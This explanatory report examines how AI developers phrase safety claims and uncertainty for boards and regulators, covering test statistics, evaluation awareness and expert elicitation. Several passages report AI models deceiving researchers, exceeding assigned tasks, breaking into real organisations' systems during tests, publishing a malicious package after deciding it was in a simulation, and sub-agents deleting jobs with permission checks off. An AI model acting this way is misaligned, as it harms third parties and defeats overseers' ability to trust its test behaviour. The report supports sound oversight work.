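# How AI developers communicate residual uncertainty to boards and regulators

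## Who oversees AI developers, and what they are told

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large models, test them, and add safeguards against misuse and malfunction. They then decide whether the remaining danger is small enough to release the model. The decision is mostly theirs, but directors, trustees and public officials can ask for reasons, and some can say no. Few of these people run tests themselves, so they rely on safety claims, which are statements that a system will not cause a named harm, or is unlikely to, under stated conditions. For example, a developer might claim that a model will not give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon while its filters are running. A director deciding whether to believe such a claim will probably never see all the evidence for it.

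### The overseers

An overseer is a body that can question or stop a developer's decision. The closest is the company's board of directors, which usually leaves detailed review to a committee. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both know how large organisations handle risk, but neither made his career in machine learning, so much depends on how the company's specialists explain their work to them.

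Anthropic also answers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a kind of body that most companies lack. The trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic rights but generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, says the trust's purpose is to help the company balance its goals as a public benefit corporation. The trustees are independent of management and investors, and they advise on major decisions. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that there were four trustees in October 2026: a global health executive, the head of a security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed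 out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

The EU AI Office has the widest remit of the public bodies that oversee AI developers. It is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and can demand documents from developers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of certain risk assessments under a 2025 state law, SB 53. Its oversight role is weak because the state attorney general is responsible for enforcement.

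The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body, though it is often wrongly listed as a regulator. Its staff test models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation. They can warn a developer or a minister about a model, but they cannot forbid its release. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes the institute, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, among the government bodies that could receive safety information from developers.

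### The documents

Developers publish a system card with a model to report tests, safeguards and known problems. Some cards run to hundreds of pages, and there is no common format. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, compared several early system cards and model cards, an older format that describes a model without the product around it. Meta broke down the training data for its LLaMA model by source, including the 4.5% that came from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2 it disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". NTIA observed that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is obscuring information or doesn't have it.

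A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for all its advanced models. It sets out which risks the developer assesses, what triggers stronger safeguards and who decides. The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework requires new safeguards or scrutiny. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Frameworks are generally public, and they have shaped legislation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on them. Anthropic's first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next threshold. The current version separates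 the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. An assurance that a model "complies with the framework" can therefore mean different things in different years.

A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from a developer's models and safeguards taken together. Anthropic has committed to publish one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff see a version with minimal redactions. The public version may omit trade secrets, private details or anything that could help an attacker, but Anthropic promises to disclose each cut and to try to justify it briefly. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, approve the report, the board and the trust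 receive it along with the internal feedback on it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into the objective the system must meet, the arguments that it does so, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

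Setting out a safety case in steps makes it easier to look for defeaters, which are reasons that would make a step fail if they were true. For example, a developer might conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed the weapons test. The possibility that the model failed on purpose is a defeater, and the developer has to rule it out or admit that it cannot. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator then uses it to make a decision. This process does not require the developer to publish any of the case.

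### Residual risk and residual uncertainty

Residual risk, which Anthropic calls "leftover risk", is the chance and size of harm that remain after safeguards are in place. Residual uncertainty is what the developer still does not know about that risk, including whether its estimate is sound. Overseers easily confuse the two because a single figure seems to cover both.

A developer might estimate that two models each have a 1% chance of causing the same harm in any one deployment. The older model's estimate comes from years of use, in which 10 of 1,000 comparable deployments caused harm. The newer model's comes from a week of tests, in which one of 100 simulated deployments caused harm. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fits the record, runs from about 0.5% to 1.8% for the older model and from about 0.03% to 5.4% for the newer one. If the next deployment of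 each caused harm, the estimate would rise to about 1.1% for the older model and about 2% for the newer one.

The difference affects what a board should do. The board would learn almost nothing from another month of testing the older model, so it can ask whether 1% is tolerable and whether more safeguards would lower it. For the newer model, another month might show whether the true figure is negligible or alarming. That is a reason to delay, but the board could not infer it from the 1% figure alone.

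Even the wider interval is too favourable to the newer model, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its test behaviour a poor guide to its behaviour in use. For the gravest harms there is no record of events to count, so developers may turn to expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. Probabilities are naturally checked for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. Nobody can run that check on catastrophes that have never happened. The estimate may also reach an overseer as a verbal probability, a word or phrase such as "very low" or "likely" used in place of a number. Two directors can agree that a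 risk is "very low" while having quite different odds in mind.

### Why overseers depend on the developer's wording

The developer holds the evidence, including the model, the logs and the failed experiments. It also chooses the tests, and a danger that nobody tested for will not appear in the results. Its staff then condense months of work into a summary that a director can read before a meeting. Kolt and colleagues describe an information deficit between industry and government, and contrast AI with aviation, where regulators can conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. They propose that developers send details of training runs only to governments, and share safety evaluations with governments, other developers and independent experts. This would narrow the deficit, though developers would still write most of what they sent.

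More disclosure does not help readers if it omits the information they need. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that different readers need different information because they face different decisions. Benchmark scores may be useful to researchers or customers but mean little to investors or policymakers. A regulator who receives many tables of scores still relies on the accompanying text to interpret them.

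The developer's own conclusions can also determine how much scrutiny it gets. Under its current policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The board and the trust normally only receive a report, but they must approve it if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. The trust can ask for an outside review in other cases, but it needs a report that is candid about the weak points to know that it should ask.

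Outsiders had the same difficulty with a cautious decision in September 2026, when OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. Several scientists welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but they had little information to judge it by. They could tell from the phrase "the bar" that the model had missed a standard, but not what the standard was. Fazl Barez of Oxford University noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.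 Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### How one sentence can change a decision

Suppose the board must decide on Friday whether to release the newer model on Monday. The company's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. In a week of tests, the model failed all of the hardest tasks but came close on two, and the testers think it would have got further with more time. If the staff wrote, "The model does not cross the threshold," the board would probably approve the release. If they wrote, "The model did not cross the threshold in one week of testing, and our testers expect longer attempts to get further," a careful board would ask for a delay. If they wrote, "We cannot rule out that the model crosses the threshold,"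 the board might allow the release on condition that the stronger safeguards were running first. All three statements are based on the same results. The first is the weakest because it presents one week's results as a general fact about the model and omits the near misses.

Anthropic faced a choice of this kind in February 2026 with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, the policy then in force required a written case on the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold", and on that finding alone the policy did not require the written case. But Anthropic added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". For that reason, it had already promised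 at the launch of the previous model to write sabotage risk reports for later, clearly more capable models, and it now published an external version of the report on Opus 4.6. An overseer who read the qualification could ask whose subjective assessments Anthropic had relied on and how far those people disagreed.

A developer can also act on preliminary evidence, before it can confirm that a model meets a risk threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed "preliminary evidence" that a forthcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, and described new safeguards as guiding the pace of development.

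### False reassurance and empty hedging

A safety claim can fail an overseer through false reassurance, which leaves the overseer more confident than the evidence warrants, or through empty hedging, which adds doubts too broad to be informative. Anthropic comes close to empty hedging when it writes of its weapons safeguards that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape" of adaptive attackers, since this would be true of any safeguard on any model. The February remark about subjective assessments is also a hedge, but it applies to one threshold and gives a reason.

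The pressure on developers to sound reassuring is partly commercial. A delayed model earns nothing while competitors sell theirs, and Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Reporting that a model has crossed a threshold also creates work for the company. Selling shares adds investors to the audience. After reading Anthropic's registration statement, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot" and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal business. That is one reader's opinion, but the incentive is clear. A careful reporting format does not by itself prevent false reassurance. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases create a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write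 or review. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

Vague warnings are safe to make because nobody can show that a statement like "significant risks may exist" was wrong. Lawyers add warnings to securities filings because a company may face lawsuits for leaving out a serious risk, while an unnecessary warning carries almost no penalty. Specialists who have seen confident predictions fail may also prefer a vague caveat to a number that could embarrass them. Mowshowitz made this criticism of registration statements, describing them as mostly repetitious boilerplate. A filing can have this fault and still play down the main danger in its opening pages, then bury it further on among generic warnings that do nothing to correct the impression.

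Formal reporting standards partly recognise that a warning can be disclosed and still be obscured. Allison-Hope and Wallace give the usual test, under which information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decisions. A true warning is arguably obscured if it appears on page 90 between two warnings that are in every filing. Overseers who see the same caveats in every report learn to skip them, and will probably skip a new one too.

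## Reporting test results: what "extensively tested" and "no known failure modes" support

Many of the assurances and warnings that overseers read are based on test results. A developer's staff give a model tasks, record and grade what it does, and summarise the outcome, often in a stock phrase such as "extensively tested" or "no known failure modes". The phrase can be true and still leave an overseer with a false belief, because readers infer more than its literal meaning.

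The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are cooperating with them and so expect them to follow certain maxims: to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to say only what they have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear and brief. A director who assumes that the company's staff follow these maxims will take "no known failure modes" to mean that somebody looked for failures, since the statement would otherwise be pointless.

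Researchers in safety engineering have used the maxims to judge how well developers communicate safety claims. In their example, a hospital system predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator, and a regulator asks for evidence that it would perform differently without ethnicity, gender and age as inputs. The developer replies that it has not trained such a version and has reason to think leaving the inputs out would not reduce the risk of bias. The reply is short and relevant, and it includes the fact the regulator most needs, that nobody ran the comparison. On this account, a well-supported safety claim counts as fallible knowledge, because it could still be false.

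The account is less useful to an overseer deciding whether to believe a developer, because it assumes the claim is true and explains how to persuade the listener of it. Also, unlike the regulator in the example, the reader of a system card usually can't ask follow-up questions, so the writer has to answer the obvious ones in advance.

### Five stock phrases

"Extensively tested" means only that someone ran what the writer considers many tests. Readers will usually also infer that the tests targeted the harm in question, that the model passed them, and that the testers would have noticed if it had not. To check these inferences, an overseer needs to know how many runs and different scenarios the tests included, how many failures occurred, and which people or firms designed and graded the tests.

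The overseer also needs to know how hard the testers tried, especially when they were testing for dangerous abilities, because a half-hearted test makes a model look weaker than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that there was a low risk it had substantially underestimated its models. A board that had heard only "extensively tested" would have had no reason to ask whether the tests had underestimated them.

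"No known failure modes" can be true of a system that nobody has tested. Read literally, it is false of every language model, since they all make mistakes, so the writer must mean serious failures but doesn't say which kinds count. The writer also doesn't say whose knowledge counts. Whoever writes a system card may not have heard about a failure that a colleague on another team saw last month.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines "known" misalignment. Mowshowitz (2026), writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, paraphrases the definition: a form and degree of misalignment is known if there is reason to think that it probably exists. He also wants to separate problems that might exist without the developer's knowledge from problems that the developer believes do not exist. An overseer could then ask for the reasons behind that belief. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately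 that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. A reader can challenge each of these claims separately, but the phrase "no known failure modes" merges them.

A developer can truthfully write "we found no evidence of" a problem after any search that turns up nothing, even a weak one. Readers tend to take this to mean that the problem is absent, but how well the result supports that conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find the problem. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to mislead its users. If a test would expose such a tendency nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm, a clean result should lower the board's estimate to about 1%. If the test would expose it only one time in five, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

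Test results alone cannot establish that a model "does not pose a significant risk". Testing can show that a model fails once in 1,000 runs, but whether that rate is significant is a value judgement, made by whoever chose the level that counts as safe enough. Readers are likely to assume that the writer's standard resembles their own. The phrase omits that level, who set it, which safeguards are assumed to be in place, and whether the risk is being compared with no risk or with the risk that other companies' models already create.

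A developer can change even a published standard. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic thinks its current models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. An overseer told only that the models were below the threshold would probably not guess that they may give significant help.

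Taken literally, "we cannot rule out" means almost nothing, because people can rule out very little with certainty. Readers therefore look for the writer's reason for including it. One director may read it as a serious warning and another as a lawyer's precaution. To tell which is right, they need to know how close the model came to the behaviour, what further test would settle the matter and how long that test would take. In February 2026, Anthropic said that one threshold was becoming harder to rule out, which was more useful because it described a trend.

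### How many published claims a reader can check

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, measured how often developers supply the missing facts. The study covered 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford University benchmarking project. Mahule graded each claim on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. Of the claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between.

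Safety claims received the worst grades, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. An unsubstantiated claim may still be true, but a reader could not tell from what the developer had published. The weak support is awkward because safety claims are the most likely to affect a decision about release.

Mahule also resampled the claims to estimate how much chance affected the main result, and got a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of claims that were well supported. That range does not account for the type of document sampled. Many model cards on Hugging Face are short and come from small teams, so the percentages may not hold for Anthropic's or OpenAI's long system cards.

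*From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's smaller audit for the same conference, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 leading developers to see whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. About 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. This suggests that length alone has not solved the problem, but it doesn't show that leading developers are worse than the rest, because the two studies used different scales. A board is better able to check such claims than the public because it can ask for the logs.

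### What 3,000 clean runs support

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent that manages customer records for businesses and wants to know how often the agent deletes a record without permission. The developer runs the agent 3,000 times and sees no unauthorized deletions. The developer expects customers to use the agent 10 million times in the first year.

Let p be the chance of a wrongful deletion in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

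(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the agent would wrongly delete 10,000 records in 10 million uses.

The bound means that an agent with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance of the rate being below 1 in 1,000, because that probability also depends on what the board had reason to believe before the test. Nor is the bound a forecast, since the true rate may be far lower. An agent that failed once in 10,000 runs would pass about 74% of the time and then delete about 1,000 records in the first year.

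The bound of 1 in 1,000 on p holds only if the graders catch every failure. If they catch only half, the bound applies to p/2, the chance of a recorded failure in each run. The bound on p itself doubles to 1 in 500, which allows 20,000 wrongful deletions. In general, the bound on p is 3/(n × d), where d is the share of failures that the graders catch.

A developer can estimate d by planting known failures among the records and counting how many the graders flag. If they flagged 50 out of 100, the true share could plausibly be as low as 40%, which would raise the bound to 1 in 400. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones. Even a rough estimate is better than leaving d out, because a reader who sees no figure will probably assume the graders miss nothing.

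### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula treats each run as a fresh draw from the conditions of real use, but test runs often repeat each other. If the staff had used only 30 different requests and run each one 100 times, and if the agent's behaviour depended entirely on the request, the 3,000 runs would count as only 30 trials and the bound would be about 1 in 10.

Runs of the same request are usually partly correlated. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per request and r is the correlation between runs of the same request. If m is 100 and r is only 0.1, 3,000 runs count as about 275 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 90. An overseer should therefore ask how many different requests were tested, as well as how many runs.

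Repeating a test also matters for models that sometimes fail, because an average score can hide how the failures are spread. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. A customer who will ask it the same questions every day needs to know whether it would be right every time, which the single-try score does not show.

Two models with 97% accuracy can have quite different patterns of error. If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on every try, it would get five tries in a row right on about 86% of questions. If it always missed the same 3% of questions, it would get all five right on 97% of them. The first model would eventually give a wrong answer to every customer who used it often. The second would repeatedly fail the few customers who asked the questions it misses, and nobody else. A regulator might well treat these cases differently,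 but could not tell from the average accuracy which one applied.

The calculation is even less valid for a determined attacker, because the bound applies to requests drawn at random from ordinary use, while an attacker chooses requests, watches the responses and adjusts. Even an unskilled attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts on a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Skill improves the odds, and an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it and share it. A count of harmless-looking runs is therefore close to irrelevant to deliberate misuse, and a useful report would instead describe the attackers in the test, including their expertise, the time they had and what they knew about the safeguards.

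Conditions of use change even when nobody is hostile. Customers may give the agent longer tasks than the testers did, connect it to other software or write in another language. Suppose 5% of real uses are of a kind the tests left out, and the agent wrongly deletes a record in one in 50 of them. Those uses alone would produce 10,000 wrongful deletions in the first year, even if the agent never failed under the tested conditions.

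Evaluation awareness raises a similar difficulty, since a model that recognises a test may treat it as a special condition. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose their main case studies from transcripts where the model did not mention being evaluated, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If the agent recognised 80% of the 3,000 runs as tests and behaved well in them for that reason, only the other 600 runs would count, and the bound would be 1 in 200. If it recognised all of them, the clean record would not support any bound.

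In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, but argues that this awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz is doubtful, and points out that a dangerously misaligned model would undermine them much more than an ordinary one. He is right that the tests are weakest in the case that matters most. A model with nothing to hide has no motive to behave better when observed, so estimates of the effect of evaluation awareness based on well-behaved models may be too low for a deceptive one.

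### Very high reliability

Engineers faced the limits of testing long before language models existed. Some aircraft functions have a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The rule of three applies to hours as well as runs, so a team would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support that target through testing. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

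Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, its chance of doing so again is roughly even. A good chance of completing a long mission without failure therefore requires a failure-free test many times longer than the mission. They concluded that evidence from the development process and from experience with similar systems could not make up for the shortfall in testing at the highest levels of reliability.

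Developers can combine safeguards to make failure less likely. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together only once in 100 million, if their failures were independent. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that nobody could confirm independence at such low rates without an impractical amount of testing. The same objection applies to developers who rely on a model's refusals, a filter and a monitor together, because someone who disguises a request well enough to get past the model may also get past the filter.

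AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can run many copies of a model cheaply. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million requires three million runs without a failure, which is feasible if each run is short and a program can grade it reliably. It is much harder if each run is a day of work by an agent and a person has to read the record. The runs also have to be repeated for each new model, since a clean record for one model is only indirect evidence about the next.

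Even when test runs are cheap, a developer cannot do enough of them to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative target of less than one in ten million per year, and demonstrating that from test results alone would take about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe. A developer that claims to meet such a target must be relying mainly on an argument about how the harm could occur, and should not imply that tests established the figure. Testing is far better at revealing problems, since a single bad run can refute such a claim.

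### "Known" depends on looking

Two failures that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 show how long a serious problem can go unnoticed inside a company that tests extensively. The first involved the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. They were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the company's models, according to The Next Web's report on the August risk report. About 50,000 people, checked by the vendors that employed them but not by Anthropic, had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.

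A search of that record in March 2026 would have found no dangerous requests, because the filters could not catch any. With d at zero, the formula gave no bound on their rate. A naive use of the rule of three on the 133 million clean exchanges would still have put the rate below 1 in 44 million. The statement "We found no evidence of misuse" would have been true, but it would not have been evidence that misuse was rare.

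Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people had written on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes.

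The later finding deserves much more weight because somebody had searched. It is weakest on red-teaming. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's misuse would have looked like ordinary work. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 and would have recognised any misuse they read, finding none in the sample is still consistent with up to about 34 transcripts of misuse among the 378, at 95% confidence. Reading all 378 would have removed that uncertainty with little extra work.

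The gap was open when Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has since raised the rating it gave then. It had left the platforms off its list of places to examine, rather than examining them and wrongly judging them safe. Anthropic also concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have other, similar problems it did not know about. That inference is reasonable, and overseers should draw it too whenever a developer discovers an old failure in a new way.

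Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the second failure, which was in the tests themselves. In hacking exercises, models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

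The earliest incidents were in April. Anthropic found them on July 24, a day after it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which its models could have obtained internet access. It started the review because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. The first two affected organisations Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Before the review, no break-ins had been recorded in those runs, so the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 1 in 47,000. The review found a rate of about 1 in 23,500, twice that bound. Four of the six runs used the same scenario, so they were hardly independent, but the bound failed mainly because few people were looking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run only automated reviews on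 a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 5% sample would have had about a 26% chance of including any of the six runs, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the break-in.

In response to this episode, Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic is sure it would notice if a model went badly wrong. He slightly overstated the facts when he wrote that the models had open access to the internet 141,006 times, since Anthropic's figure is for runs in which they could have obtained it. But his question is fair, and a developer should be able to answer it before writing "no known failure modes".

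In these incidents, some models also behaved worse because they believed that everything was a test, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better in a test. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Another model, built by Anthropic for internal research, stopped when it realised that its target was real.

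The UK AI Security Institute found a much higher rate in a test that deliberately gave models internet access. Models acted against real targets without authorisation in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of one challenge, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The institute included a model from OpenAI and counted a wider range of actions than break-ins, so its rate is not directly comparable with the 0.004% in Anthropic's review. The difference is still large enough that either percentage is almost meaningless without the test conditions.

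Sometimes a company learns of a failure only from the damage it causes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Its sub-agents ran with their permission checks off and no monitoring, and one deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

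Developers can test how likely they are to notice a failure before an accident happens. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. An overseer could reasonably ask for the results of such a test alongside any claim that begins "we found no evidence of".

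### The five phrases rewritten

*Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommends asking what exactly the developer is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence shows that the claim is valid given that test. The versions below answer these questions for the record-keeping agent, with invented details and graders who catch about half of all failures.

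| Stock phrase | A version that an overseer could check |
|---|---|
| "The agent has been extensively tested." | "Our staff ran the agent 3,000 times in May, each time on a different customer database, in sessions of up to an hour. They gave it the same tools and permissions that customers will give it. Nobody outside the company designed or graded the tests." |
| "There are no known failure modes." | "Neither the May tests nor our incident log contains a wrongful deletion. We asked all four teams that use the agent. We have not tested it on databases in languages other than English, or against people trying to trick it." |
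| "We found no evidence of wrongful deletion." | "Our graders flagged no wrongful deletions in 3,000 runs. They caught 50 of the 100 that we planted. If the runs were independent and resembled real use, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 500." |
| "The agent does not pose a significant risk." | "At 10 million uses a year, our tests leave room for up to 20,000 wrongful deletions. Customers can restore a deleted record for 30 days. The product team considers 25,000 recoverable deletions a year acceptable, and the board has not reviewed that limit." |
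| "We cannot rule out problems in longer sessions." | "We ran 20 sessions of eight hours. In two of them the agent prepared a deletion without asking, then cancelled it. Another 200 sessions would take two weeks. We recommend limiting sessions to one hour until then." |

The new versions are less reassuring, although the agent and the test results are the same. But the board can respond to them by asking to see the planted failures, questioning the limit of 25,000 or refusing to release the agent outside English-speaking markets. If the company's log later turns out to contain a wrongful deletion from April, the board will know that the second statement was false. It could never have shown that "no known failure modes" was false, because the staff could always reply that they had not known about the failure.

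These versions are several times longer than the originals, and a board that received every test result in this form would stop reading. Grice's maxim against giving more information than the purpose requires also applies here. The developer can keep the short phrases for minor matters, write out in full the few claims on which the decision depends, and provide the rest of the test record to any director who asks.

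## Collecting and reporting expert judgement

Customers of the record-keeping agent can restore a deleted record for 30 days, but only if they notice it is missing. Suppose a director asks how likely it is that a customer will notice too late and permanently lose thousands of records. The developer cannot estimate this from the 3,000 test runs, because each lasted an hour at most and no real customer was watching for mistakes. It has to ask people who know how such agents fail and how long businesses take to spot missing data.

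Analysts turn to expert elicitation when a decision is pressing and the data are missing or uninformative, as Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*. AI developers are often in that position, and not only with harms that have never happened. A board that approves the budget for a training run needs some view of a model that does not exist yet. Even when a model is finished, its tests may be saturated, meaning that models score so high on them that another high score gives the developer little information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), reported that most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability were saturated.

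### An elicitation step by step

The staff first have to write a question whose answer nobody could dispute afterwards. "Could the agent cause serious data loss?" is too vague, because one expert may take "serious" to mean losing an afternoon's work and another may take it to mean bankrupting a customer. A better version is "In the 12 months after release, will at least one customer permanently lose 10,000 or more records because the agent deleted them without permission?"

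They then choose the experts. The engineer who built the agent knows it best but wants it released. A consultant who recovers lost databases and an analyst who assesses data-loss claims for an insurer have no stake in its release, but they have used it for only a week. A panel made up only of employees would share the company's blind spots, while outsiders alone might not understand how the software works.

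The three experts read the same file, including the test results and their limits, and each privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it. If they talked first, two of them might shift their estimates towards that of the most senior or confident expert. The engineer writes 0.01%, the analyst 5% and the consultant 10%.

A facilitator with no stake in the release shows the experts all three answers and leads a discussion of the reasons. The analyst has been counting records that customers could recover from their own backups, which the question excludes. The engineer has assumed that any business would notice 10,000 missing records within a day, but the consultant describes a client that took seven weeks. The experts then give second estimates, again in private. The engineer moves up to 0.1%, the analyst comes down to 1% and the consultant stays at 10%.

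Nobody has to agree. The discussion has cleared up a misreading of the question and shown that the real dispute is about how long customers take to notice. The company could investigate that by asking 50 customers.

### What a single figure hides

The staff now have to combine the estimates. The mean is (0.1 + 1 + 10)/3, or 3.7%. The median, the middle answer, is 1%. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.1 × 1 × 10, which is also 1%.

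Whether the company uses 3.7% or 1% as the probability of a permanent loss can change its decision. Suppose such a loss would cost $20 million, and keeping deleted records for a year instead of 30 days would cost $400,000 and almost eliminate the risk. The longer period is worth the cost at 3.7%, where the expected loss is $740,000, but not at 1%, where it is $200,000. The break-even probability is 2%, and none of the three experts gave an estimate near it.

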